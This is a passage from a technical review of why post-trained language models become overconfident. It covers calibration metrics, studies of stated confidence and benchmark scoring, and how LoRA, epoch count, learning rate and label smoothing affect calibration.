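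An uninformative model that gives every option 25% has a Brier score of 0.1875. After the change, the instruct models on average scored slightly better than this when confidence was read from phrases and worse with the other two readings, so the remedy lowered inflated ratings without making them very informative. Models differed widely, however, and with phrases both Qwen3 models reached a Brier score of about 0.06 while the larger Llama model stayed at 0.35.

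The remedy also applies only to confidence requested after the answer. It doesn't change the probabilities with which the model chooses its answer.

### Is it really ownership?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the gap as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Their experiment shows that the presentation changes confidence, but it doesn't separate the effect of authorship from other possible causes.

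Besides the role label, the two versions differ in wording ("your answer" or "the answer") and in the number of turns (three or one). The user version also looks more like an ordinary quiz, a format in which base models do well. The models hadn't chosen most of the answers that the assistant version attributed to them, since three of every four were wrong options the researchers had inserted. A cleaner test would change only the label and keep the wording and number of turns the same.

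Independent evidence suggests that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final choice with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 21 points and reduced how often the model changed its answer from 32.5% to 13.1%. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, Gemma changed its answer about equally often whether the first answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

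This control is stronger because the prompt showed an answer in both conditions, attributed either to the model itself or to another model. However, it measured how often the model changed its answer, and the published comparison doesn't include the corresponding change in confidence.

Kim and Kang found a smaller preference when they inserted wrong answers after the prompt without saying who had written them. Models gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. The most likely reason is that a model gives answers it rates as plausible, and still rates them as plausible later. That can't explain the ownership experiment, which compared identical answers, but it means that a model will still be biased toward its own answer when the answer is relabelled as the user's.

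None of these experiments shows that finetuning causes the effect. The ownership experiment compared the two versions only in instruct models, and a base model might also rate an answer more highly after a transcript in which one speaker gives it. To find out where the preference comes from, researchers would need to run the same test on a base model and on checkpoints saved after each stage of post-training.

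### What the model still represents

If the way of asking can change a model's confidence this much, the model may still have better information about its own accuracy than it expresses. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for that information inside Gemma 3 27B and found a representation of confidence at the line break directly after the answer. When they replaced it with the one from a question on which the model had been unsure, the model stated lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. The representation also predicted stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities did alone, so stated confidence isn't just those probabilities put into words.

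Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models' internal states contain information about how likely they are to be right, but their stated confidence fails to reflect it. They trained a linear predictor on the internal states of the Qwen2.5 7B base model, and its output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts. The direction in the internal states that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that tracked stated confidence.

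They then took the stated-confidence direction from base models and applied it to the instruct versions. Llama 3.1 8B's instruct model normally stated 88% confidence on average. Adding the direction raised the average to 96%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 11%. The mechanism for stating low confidence therefore remains after post-training, though the model rarely uses it.

This is limited evidence that a model's information about its own accuracy survives instruction finetuning. The direction that transferred was for the confidence a model states, and the published accuracy predictor is for a base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* provides some further evidence, since its truth classifier worked almost as well on an instruct model as on the base model it came from. But the classifier separated true statements from false ones, and it could still do so if finetuning had removed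 the information about how often the model's own answers are right. Applying an accuracy predictor from a base model directly to its instruct version would test whether that information survives.

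## Why does better capability not bring better calibration?

Accuracy depends on which answer a model ranks first, while calibration depends on how much probability that answer gets. Training can therefore improve the ranking without correcting the probabilities. More accurate instruct models tend to have lower calibration error, but much of the difference arises simply because a model that is rarely wrong has less room to be overconfident. Models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in calibration. For example, two leading models that get about 46% of a very hard exam right have calibration errors of 20 and 51 points.

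### The same answer at four temperatures

Developers divide every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. This makes the probabilities flatter or sharper but can't change their order. Suppose a model produces the logits from the earlier four-option question (2, 1, 0 and 0) for many questions, and its top answer is right on 61% of them.

| Temperature | Logits after division | Confidence in top answer | Accuracy | ECE |
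|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 20, 10, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The model gives the same answers in every row, so its accuracy never changes, but it goes from underconfident to perfectly calibrated to badly overconfident. (For answers of several tokens the separation is looser, because temperature acts on every token and can change which complete answer is most common.)

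Accuracy can also rise while confidence stays the same. An overconfident model's ECE then falls, even though the model is no better at judging its own answers. This is probably what happened when Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO.

### A ceiling on overconfidence

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE on top answers is its average confidence c minus its accuracy a. Confidence can't exceed 1, so

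ECE = c − a ≤ 1 − a

A model that is always certain reaches this ceiling, as the last row of the table nearly does. The ceiling is 0.40 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.02 for one that is right 98% of the time. The ceiling applies only to overconfidence. On four-option questions, the top answer has a probability of at least 25%, so an underconfident model with 98% accuracy could in principle have an ECE of 0.73.

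A low ECE in a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that is always 100% confident and right 98% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* similarly argues that, of two models that are both right 90% of the time, the one with low confidence in its wrong answers is more useful.

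Dividing ECE by its ceiling gives a rough way to compare models of different accuracy:

(c − a) / (1 − a) = 1 − (1 − c) / (1 − a)

Here 1 − c is the error rate that the model's confidence implies, and 1 − a is its actual error rate. The result is 0 if the two match and 1 if the model is always certain. This measure helps separate real improvements in calibration from those that come from higher accuracy alone, though it isn't standard.

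### Accuracy and calibration across models

Nakkiran and colleagues looked for a relationship between capability and calibration on open-ended questions. They would have preferred to measure capability by parameters, computing power and training data, but developers often don't publish these, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

The study found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered without chain-of-thought. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. Among overconfident configurations, which were mostly instruct models, there was little correlation beyond what the ceiling produces.

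Underconfident configurations, such as base models using chain-of-thought, also showed little correlation between accuracy and calibration error, except that the error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues are unsure whether that pattern is robust. It isn't mathematically necessary, since a model whose most common answer is always right would still be underconfident if that answer made up only half of its samples.

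The table shows the ceiling in more detail, using Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU results for their six instruct models with the chat template.

| Instruct model | Error rate (the ceiling) | ECE | ECE as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 | 0.167 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.207 | 0.109 | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.270 | 0.242 | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.168 | 0.137 | 82% |
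| Gemma 3 4B | 0.419 | 0.421 | 101% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.255 | 0.245 | 96% |

Gemma 3 27B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (74.5% against 69.1%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.245 against 0.167. Proskurina and colleagues measured a similar pattern on MMLU, where their Qwen2.5 7B instruct model was about 3 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B but had an ECE more than three times as high.

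Within each family, the larger model had the lower ECE, but the last column barely changes with size. The smaller Llama model's confidence implied an error rate of 14%, but it was wrong 31% of the time. For the larger one, the figures were 10% and 21%. Both made about twice as many errors as their confidence implied, so the larger model's lower ECE came almost entirely from its being right more often. Only Qwen3 improved noticeably in the last column, from 89% to 82%.

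Gemma 3 4B's calibration error is slightly above the ceiling. This is possible because the ceiling is strict only for a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, and a few correct answers given with low confidence can add a little error.

The shares differ far more between model families than within them. This fits Oh and Hwang's suggestion that each developer's post-training data and algorithms explain most of the variation, but three families are too few to establish this.

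Across the six instruct models, accuracy and ECE have a correlation of −0.87, so the more accurate models tended to have lower ECE. Without Gemma 3 4B, the correlation weakens to −0.54. For the six base models, it is only −0.11. These correlations are very uncertain with so few models, but the difference between instruct and base models is what the ceiling would produce, because base models are so far below their ceilings that the ceiling hardly affects their ECE.

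### Does size help after all?

Older studies of base models found that size improves calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found this in almost all of their multiple-choice tests, and Zhu and colleagues found it for names and MMLU in the Pythia models. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge these results but report no such improvement in semantic calibration.

Both sets of findings may be right, because they come from different ways of measuring confidence. To be calibrated on answer letters, a model has to connect each letter to the option beside it, and small models may do this badly. Repeated sampling doesn't require this skill. Also, if even the smallest models are well calibrated when they answer in their own words, larger ones have little room to improve on them.

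Size may also help calibration indirectly. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues has no term for model size, but it requires that a model be able to predict its own answers. A very small model may not meet this condition, as the smallest Qwen2.5 base model did not for full-sentence answers. Once a model is large enough to meet it on a given kind of question, the theory gives no reason to expect that more size will improve calibration further.

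The older findings also concern pretraining, and a large base model can still lose its calibration during post-training. GPT-4 was among the most capable models of its time, yet post-training made its ECE about ten times as high. The evidence that size helps a model become calibrated is therefore stronger than the evidence that size protects its calibration from post-training.

### Leading models on a very hard exam

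Most of this evidence comes from small open models. For leading closed models, the best public source is a leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which lists accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. The exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Each model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer as a percentage.

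The calibration error here is a root mean square (RMS) instead of a plain average:

RMS error = √( Σ (n(b) / N) × (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. A model that always states 100% has an RMS error of about 100 minus its accuracy, so the ceiling is still a useful comparison, though no longer a strict limit. The table averages the published figures within three bands of accuracy.

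| Accuracy | Models | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5 | 58.8 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5 | 81.6 |
| Under 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9 | 93.7 |

Calibration error falls from about 80 points to 45 as accuracy rises, but the error of a model that is always certain would fall too. The models' error is 85% of the always-certain model's error in the lowest accuracy band, 74% in the middle band and 76% in the highest. Calibration may really improve from the lowest band to the middle one, but not from the middle band to the highest.

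Individual models vary much more than these averages. The second and third most accurate models are right 46.50% and 46.44% of the time, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The first can't have stated an average confidence above about 67%, while the second has nearly the error it would have if it were always certain. The most accurate model, at 54.80%, has an error of 39. A model with an accuracy of only 20.32% has an error of 34, lower than every more accurate model except the one at 20.

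The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists some February 2026 results by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4%, but Gemini's calibration error was higher, at 50 compared with 46. GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 31.6% and a calibration error of 49.

The exam probably exaggerates overconfidence, because its makers kept only questions that several leading models had got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right. On a test made up of only the 300 it got wrong, its confidence would still be 70% but its accuracy would be 0, a calibration error of 70 points. This effect should be strongest for the models used to select the questions and weaker for later models, although later models may share some of the same misconceptions.

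Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, since a confident right answer then counts as a confident mistake. According to the wiki article, a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's makers partly replicated this finding and have since released a version that they continue to correct. Neither problem explains why two models with the same accuracy on the same questions differ by 31 points.

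### Models that underestimate themselves

Variengien (December 2026) reported in *LLMs don't know who they are* that recent models underestimated their own capabilities, which looks like the opposite problem. The models were asked to predict their score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable is much more capable.

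Web access and the chance to test themselves by writing code barely changed the models' estimates. Most of the change came when the models found out how recent their training data were and concluded that they must be later models. Variengien suggests that the estimates reflect pretraining text about older models more than evidence from the models' own behaviour. The post presents these as quick experimental results, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

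A model can underestimate its overall ability and still be overconfident in its individual answers. For example, it might predict a score of 60% on an exam, give each answer 95% confidence, and score 75%. Its prediction is then 15 points too low, and its average confidence is 20 points too high. The two should agree, because average confidence is also a prediction of the score, but ordinary training on text doesn't force them to.

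A second study from late 2026, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026), comes closer to measuring calibration on single answers. It tested models on dated American facts from 1999 to 2026, such as stock prices and interest-rate decisions, to check whether a model that "predicts" past markets already knows the outcome. GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It was right on 61% of those it said it didn't know, where guessing would have scored about 27%.

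If these percentages all cover the same facts, GPT-5 must have been right on nearly everything it claimed to know, since being right on all of it would give an overall accuracy of 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.61 = 0.76. Its claims would then separate safer answers from riskier ones quite well. Saying "I'm guessing" also isn't clearly a mistake for answers that are right 61% of the time, because the models had to choose between knowing and guessing and couldn't state a probability.

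The models also erred in the other direction, claiming knowledge for up to seven quarters past the point where their measured knowledge ended. When the prompt set a date in the past, most claims of prior knowledge disappeared, but accuracy stayed the same. As in the experiments on ownership and prompt wording, the prompt changed what the models reported about themselves but not what they could answer.

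Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which four older chatbots, like the human participants, tended to overestimate their performance at trivia, at predicting American football games and Academy Awards, and at a drawing game like Pictionary. The models and tasks differ too much from those in the 2026 studies to show that models have moved from overestimating to underestimating themselves.

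### Better use of confidence

The strongest evidence that capability does help comes from experiments on how models use their confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) borrowed from research on animals to design tasks in which a model does better if it acts on an estimate of how likely it is to be right, rather than asking models about themselves. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of this ability on factual and reasoning questions, and of the ability to anticipate what answers they would give.

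A model can be overconfident even when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is 99% confident in its right answers and 90% confident in its wrong ones can use the difference to decide when to ask for help, but 90% is far too high for answers that are all wrong. Better capability may therefore improve this separation without reducing overconfidence.

A model can also know what it will answer without knowing whether that answer is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions like those in the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they instead tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model's answers concentrated on one option.

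The models learned to track the consistency of their answers early in training, and this carried over to new datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on data similar to the training data. On an unfamiliar subject, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would therefore tend to predict that its answer is correct.

These results suggest one reason why general capability isn't enough for good calibration. A model can learn from its own outputs how consistent its answers are, but to learn how often its consistent answers in a subject are wrong, it needs the correct answers to questions in that subject. In a well-calibrated base model, consistency is a good guide to accuracy. Post-training often increases consistency more than accuracy, so a model that bases its confidence on consistency will be overconfident.

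### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Capability also rises without calibration because developers mostly compete on tests that ignore confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

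Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60, and on the other 40 its best guess is right a quarter of the time.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| Answer only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

An accuracy leaderboard puts the strategy of guessing 10 points ahead, even though guessing produces 30 wrong answers. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will tend to keep the one that guesses.

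Making wrong answers cost something changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns p − k × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. To do well, a model needs accurate confidence near the threshold.

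Right-or-wrong scoring explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model that reports 25% confidence in its guesses and is right 25% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it gets the same score as a model that gives the same answers with 95% confidence. The scoring therefore fails to correct inflated confidence, but something else has to inflate it, such as finetuning on one answer per prompt or reward models that score confident wording higher. Scoring could contribute more directly if training against "I don't know" also teaches models to sound certain. It can't fully explain overconfidence, though, because developers all face much the same benchmarks and their models differ widely in calibration.

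*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* proposes including a calibration score with every benchmark result and adding a column for it to leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues would instead change the main score to penalize confident errors more than abstentions. The two proposals are compatible, and both now exist in some form. The *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard has a calibration column but still ranks models by accuracy.

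### A test that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, scores models on a scale from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for refusals. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test that November, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it gave relatively few wrong answers. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, which ranked below it, scored well mainly because they were more accurate, and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of all the models.

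*Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* defines the test's hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. But it gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and under that definition the two can't add up to more than 100%. The figures would make sense if the rate were how often a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of only the questions it didn't get right.

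On that reading, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered about 40% of all questions wrongly and declined only 6%. Claude Opus 4.5, with an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, answered 33% wrongly and declined 24%. Gemini's net score would be about 14 and Claude's about 10, so Gemini's higher accuracy outweighed the extra wrong answers it gave by declining less often. Each model was right on about 57% of the questions it attempted.

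On the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. These two decline about 96 of every 100 questions they don't get right. A model with high accuracy could hardly do this unless its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The questions or scoring may have changed since 2025, so these figures can't be compared exactly with those from that year.

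LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, with a small fraction of the leading models' capacity. Declining to answer when unsure evidently doesn't require great capability. But a model can also reach a low rate by declining almost every question, which would leave its net score near zero. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

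## Which training settings limit the damage?

The evidence is strongest for label smoothing. It lowered ECE on MMLU in nine out of nine finetuning runs, by more than half in seven, and barely changed accuracy. Training for only one or two epochs probably helps too. LoRA often gives better-calibrated models than full finetuning, but it offers little protection once the adapter has learned the new task as thoroughly as full finetuning would.

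### LoRA or full finetuning?

Full finetuning changes every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + (α / r) × B × A

Training changes only A and B. B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r is called the rank, and α sets the size of the addition. Zhu and colleagues used a rank of 8 on two attention matrices in each layer of LLaMA-7B. At that rank, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

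Finetuning LLaMA on Alpaca and OpenAssistant with LoRA gave better calibration on ordinary text, names and MMLU than full finetuning did. With LoRA, expected calibration error often rose by only about 0.001 over more epochs, while full finetuning raised it visibly. After one epoch on Alpaca with LoRA, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before finetuning.

LoRA may reduce forgetting because it freezes the original weights and trains only added low-rank matrices. Pretraining built features that support calibrated answers on many subjects, and a small dataset can't overwrite the frozen weights that produce them. The added matrices still change these features by altering what each layer computes, but their low rank limits how the features can change.

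*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) examined how LoRA changes a model's writing. The researchers generated responses with finetuned Llama 2 models, then checked at each token what the base model would have predicted from the same preceding text. After LoRA finetuning, the two models' predictions differed mainly in the first 5% of each sentence, and the base model would usually have continued with the same token. Full finetuning shifted the predictions throughout. LoRA thus seems to teach a model mostly how to begin a sentence, while the content still comes from pretraining. That would protect calibration if overconfidence comes from training on the content of answers.

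A weakness of both experiments is that LoRA may simply have trained less. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested many settings on nine models and found that the best learning rate for LoRA, about 0.001, was roughly 33 times the best rate for full finetuning. Ghosh and colleagues used 0.00005 for both methods, which is probably far too low for LoRA. Zhu and colleagues gave LoRA a higher rate, but they also added dropout and changed far fewer matrices, and they didn't compare the two methods at equal training loss.

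LoRA seems to protect calibration much less when it does learn the task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught the instruct version of Qwen3 4B facts about 200 fictional authors. LoRA reached 82.3% accuracy on the new facts, and full finetuning reached 83.5%. The Brier score of the model's stated confidence on TruthfulQA worsened by 0.149 with LoRA and 0.147 with full finetuning.

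The duplicate-question experiment by He and colleagues also suggests that LoRA does not reliably prevent overconfidence. They used LoRA to train all three versions of their model, and the two trained on the answer letter still became overconfident.

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B had a lower ECE on ARC-Challenge after LoRA (0.165) than after full finetuning (0.298), but it was also more accurate (81.4% versus 66.8%). If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 98% with LoRA and 97% with full finetuning, so the LoRA model's lower ECE came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence.

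LoRA can also make a model underconfident. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LoRA with full finetuning on RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text instead of writing it. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the test questions were of the same kind as the training data. Full finetuning gave an ECE of 0.018 with an average confidence of 96%. LoRA gave about 0.15 with an average confidence of 76% or 80%, depending on its rank, so the LoRA models were almost certainly underconfident. Each setup was run only once. *HypeLoRA* (2026) tested a larger RoBERTa on several classification tasks. LoRA had the lower ECE on two of them, and full finetuning had the lower ECE on two others.

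LoRA generally limits how much finetuning changes a model's confidence. This helps when finetuning would otherwise make the model overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but hurts when higher confidence is warranted. On the task itself, O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA typically achieved 98% of full finetuning's reduction in validation loss.

Some LoRA variants address confidence directly. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) treats the adapter as uncertain and averages the model's predictions over four random draws of it. On Llama 2 7B, this gave better accuracy and a lower ECE than ordinary LoRA on WinoGrande-S, the smallest training set in the comparison and the one most likely to cause overconfidence. It had a lower ECE than C-LoRA, a similar method, on only two of six tests. Averaging also requires running the model several times for each answer.

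### How many epochs?

In almost all of Zhu and colleagues' instruction-finetuning runs, calibration got worse with each additional epoch, whereas longer pretraining had mostly improved it. They attribute the difference to the small size of the instruction datasets. This fits the argument that repeatedly showing a model one answer per prompt pushes it towards assigning that answer 100% probability.

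O'Neill and colleagues found a related pattern on four datasets from business customers, covering tasks such as leasing and customer support. Validation loss, the cross-entropy on held-out examples, was lowest after about two epochs and then rose. Response quality, as scored by an automated judge, didn't improve with the extra epochs, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss, but the best number of epochs stayed at about two.

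Calibration wasn't measured, but growing overconfidence would make validation loss rise while answer quality stayed steady. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right on 70% of new questions. At 70% confidence its average loss is 0.61. At 90% it is 0.76, and at 97% it is 1.07, although the model gives exactly the same answers. Validation loss is therefore a useful warning sign that is easy to compute. However, the held-out examples come from the same narrow data, so the loss can stay low while the model becomes overconfident on everything else.

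### A smaller learning rate

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, which should leave more of the base model intact. In the experiment with invented authors, a small learning rate reduced the average drop on four general benchmarks from 9.6 points to 1.5, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. Prashant and colleagues give no calibration result for that run.

They propose a schedule called FINCH, which lowers the learning rate only when the training loss is high. They prove that the harm a single update can do to old abilities is at most about

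C × η × √L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch and C is a constant that depends on the network. FINCH keeps this product steady by setting η in proportion to 1 / √L, up to a maximum. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. The proof gives only an upper limit on the harm, and it covers a simpler optimiser than the one in the experiments.

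The table shows their results for the invented authors. The last two columns are changes on TruthfulQA relative to the starting model.

| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | Brier score, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 83.5% | −13.9 points | +0.147 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 points | +0.149 |
| Penalty for leaving the original weights | 83.5% | −12.0 points | +0.136 |
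| Averaging with the original weights | 82.5% | −19.9 points | +0.175 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 points | +0.091 |
| Ignoring high-loss tokens (STM) | 53.8% | −0.7 points | +0.019 |

FINCH had by far the smallest rise in Brier score among the methods that learned the new facts. STM did even better, but only because it learned almost nothing.

However, the Brier score also depends on accuracy. If a model always states 100% confidence, losing 13.9 points of accuracy would alone add 0.139 to its score. Lost accuracy could explain nearly all of the damage from ordinary finetuning, but only about 0.026 of the 0.091 increase with FINCH. FINCH clearly protected the model's accuracy, but these figures don't show that it kept confidence any closer to accuracy. An ECE for each method would show whether it did.

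### Staying close to the base model

The table includes two more direct ways to keep the finetuned model close to the original. The first adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones. The second averages the two sets of weights after training. The penalty reduced the damage slightly, while averaging increased it.

This is a weak test of the idea because Prashant and colleagues tuned each method for accuracy on the new task, which favours settings that let the model change a lot. A stronger penalty might have preserved more calibration but lowered accuracy by a few points, which someone who cares about calibration might accept.

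Another approach is replay, which mixes pretraining text into the finetuning data. The theory of proper losses gives a good reason to expect replay to work, because the loss would keep correcting the model's errors on broad text while it learns the new task. Prashant and colleagues don't test replay, and say it is rarely possible because developers keep most pretraining data private. That objection seems too strong, since developers can replay their own data, some open models come with their full pretraining text, and general web text might serve for the rest. It is still unknown whether replay preserves calibration, but testing this would take fairly few resources.

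### Label smoothing

Ordinary finetuning trains towards a target that gives 100% to the correct token. Label smoothing takes away a share β of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary. The loss becomes

L = −(1 − β) × log p(y) − (β / K) × Σ log p(k)

where y is the correct token and the sum runs over every token k. Its slope with respect to the correct token's logit is

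∂L/∂z(y) = p(y) − (1 − β + β / K)

With β = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, training raises the correct token's probability to just over 90% instead of 100%, and lowers it if it goes above that point.

Rearranging the loss shows a second effect:

L = −log p(y) + β × (z(y) − average logit)

Label smoothing is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty for raising the correct token's logit far above the average logit. Scaling up all the logits, the simplest way for a model to become overconfident, increases this penalty.

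Huang and colleagues compared training without smoothing (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.1) for three base models and three instruction datasets. Each cell lists the two ECEs on MMLU in that order.

| Finetuning data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

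After finetuning on Tulu 3, the average ECE was 0.162 without smoothing and 0.020 with it. Across the nine runs, accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.1 points. ECE also fell in every run on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Even with smoothing, every model was worst calibrated after finetuning on Alpaca.

The penalty on large logits probably explains the improvement better than the limit of about 90% does, because the penalty can also keep confidence lower on new questions. The limit leaves 10%, which smoothing divides among more than 100,000 tokens in a Llama 3 model, so each wrong answer letter gets a probability of less than one in a million. If a researcher then rescales the four letters' probabilities to add up to 100%, a memorised answer still has almost all of the total.

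Smoothing also reduces calibration error in languages that the finetuning data don't cover. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* applied it only to the usual instruction data, and average ECE over 42 languages fell in all six runs. For Gemma finetuned on OpenHermes, smoothing lowered ECE from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly below the base model's 0.051. Llama and Mistral ended with slightly higher ECE than their base models. In Yoruba, smoothing reduced overconfidence without changing accuracy.

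The gains were smaller on MMLU-ProX, where Llama's ECE after finetuning on OpenHermes fell from 0.159 to 0.153. According to the paper, heavy smoothing can also lower accuracy, so β needs tuning.

Smoothing can also require more memory. Memory-saving implementations of cross-entropy avoid storing a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and many don't support smoothing, which needs all the logits. For 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, a standard implementation used 28 gigabytes to compute the smoothed loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation that uses 1.2 gigabytes and runs faster.

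### Why smoothing may help small models less

When Huang and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data, label smoothing clearly helped the largest model, but the smaller the model, the less it helped. They argue that it is hard for small models with large vocabularies to become overconfident.

If a token's logit exceeds all the others by at most G, its probability can't exceed

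1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−G))

With a gap of 10, this limit is 41% for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 15% for one of 128,000. A model with a larger vocabulary therefore needs a larger gap to be equally confident. Huang and colleagues prove that the possible size of the logits grows with the square root of the number of features in the last layer. A small model has fewer features, so its probabilities may have to stay flatter. Smoothing flattens them further, which doesn't help a model that isn't overconfident.

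The argument is sound but incomplete, because the limit also depends on the size of the weights and features, which the number of features doesn't determine. With a gap of 15, the limit for 128,000 tokens is already 96%.

Gemma 2 2B is an exception. It has only 2,304 features and a vocabulary of about 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to softcapping, a function in Gemma 2 that keeps logits within a fixed range. But softcapping makes large logits smaller, and by their own theorem smaller logits force the probabilities to be flatter, so it should have made overconfidence harder. Developers are better off measuring whether their model is overconfident than predicting it from its size and vocabulary.

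### Treating known and new examples differently

Wang and colleagues found that questions a model can already answer do the most to inflate its confidence. Their method, CogCalib, restrains training on those examples and leaves the rest alone. It has four steps:

1. The model first trains briefly in the ordinary way to pick up the style of the answers. Otherwise, a high loss might reflect unfamiliar wording instead of missing knowledge.
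2. The model answers a small set of examples drawn from the training data, usually 200 to 1,000. The algorithm records the loss on each correct answer and whether the model got the question right.
3. It tries many loss thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. It repeats this search as training continues, for example after every epoch.
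4. For each training example, it compares the loss with the threshold t and applies

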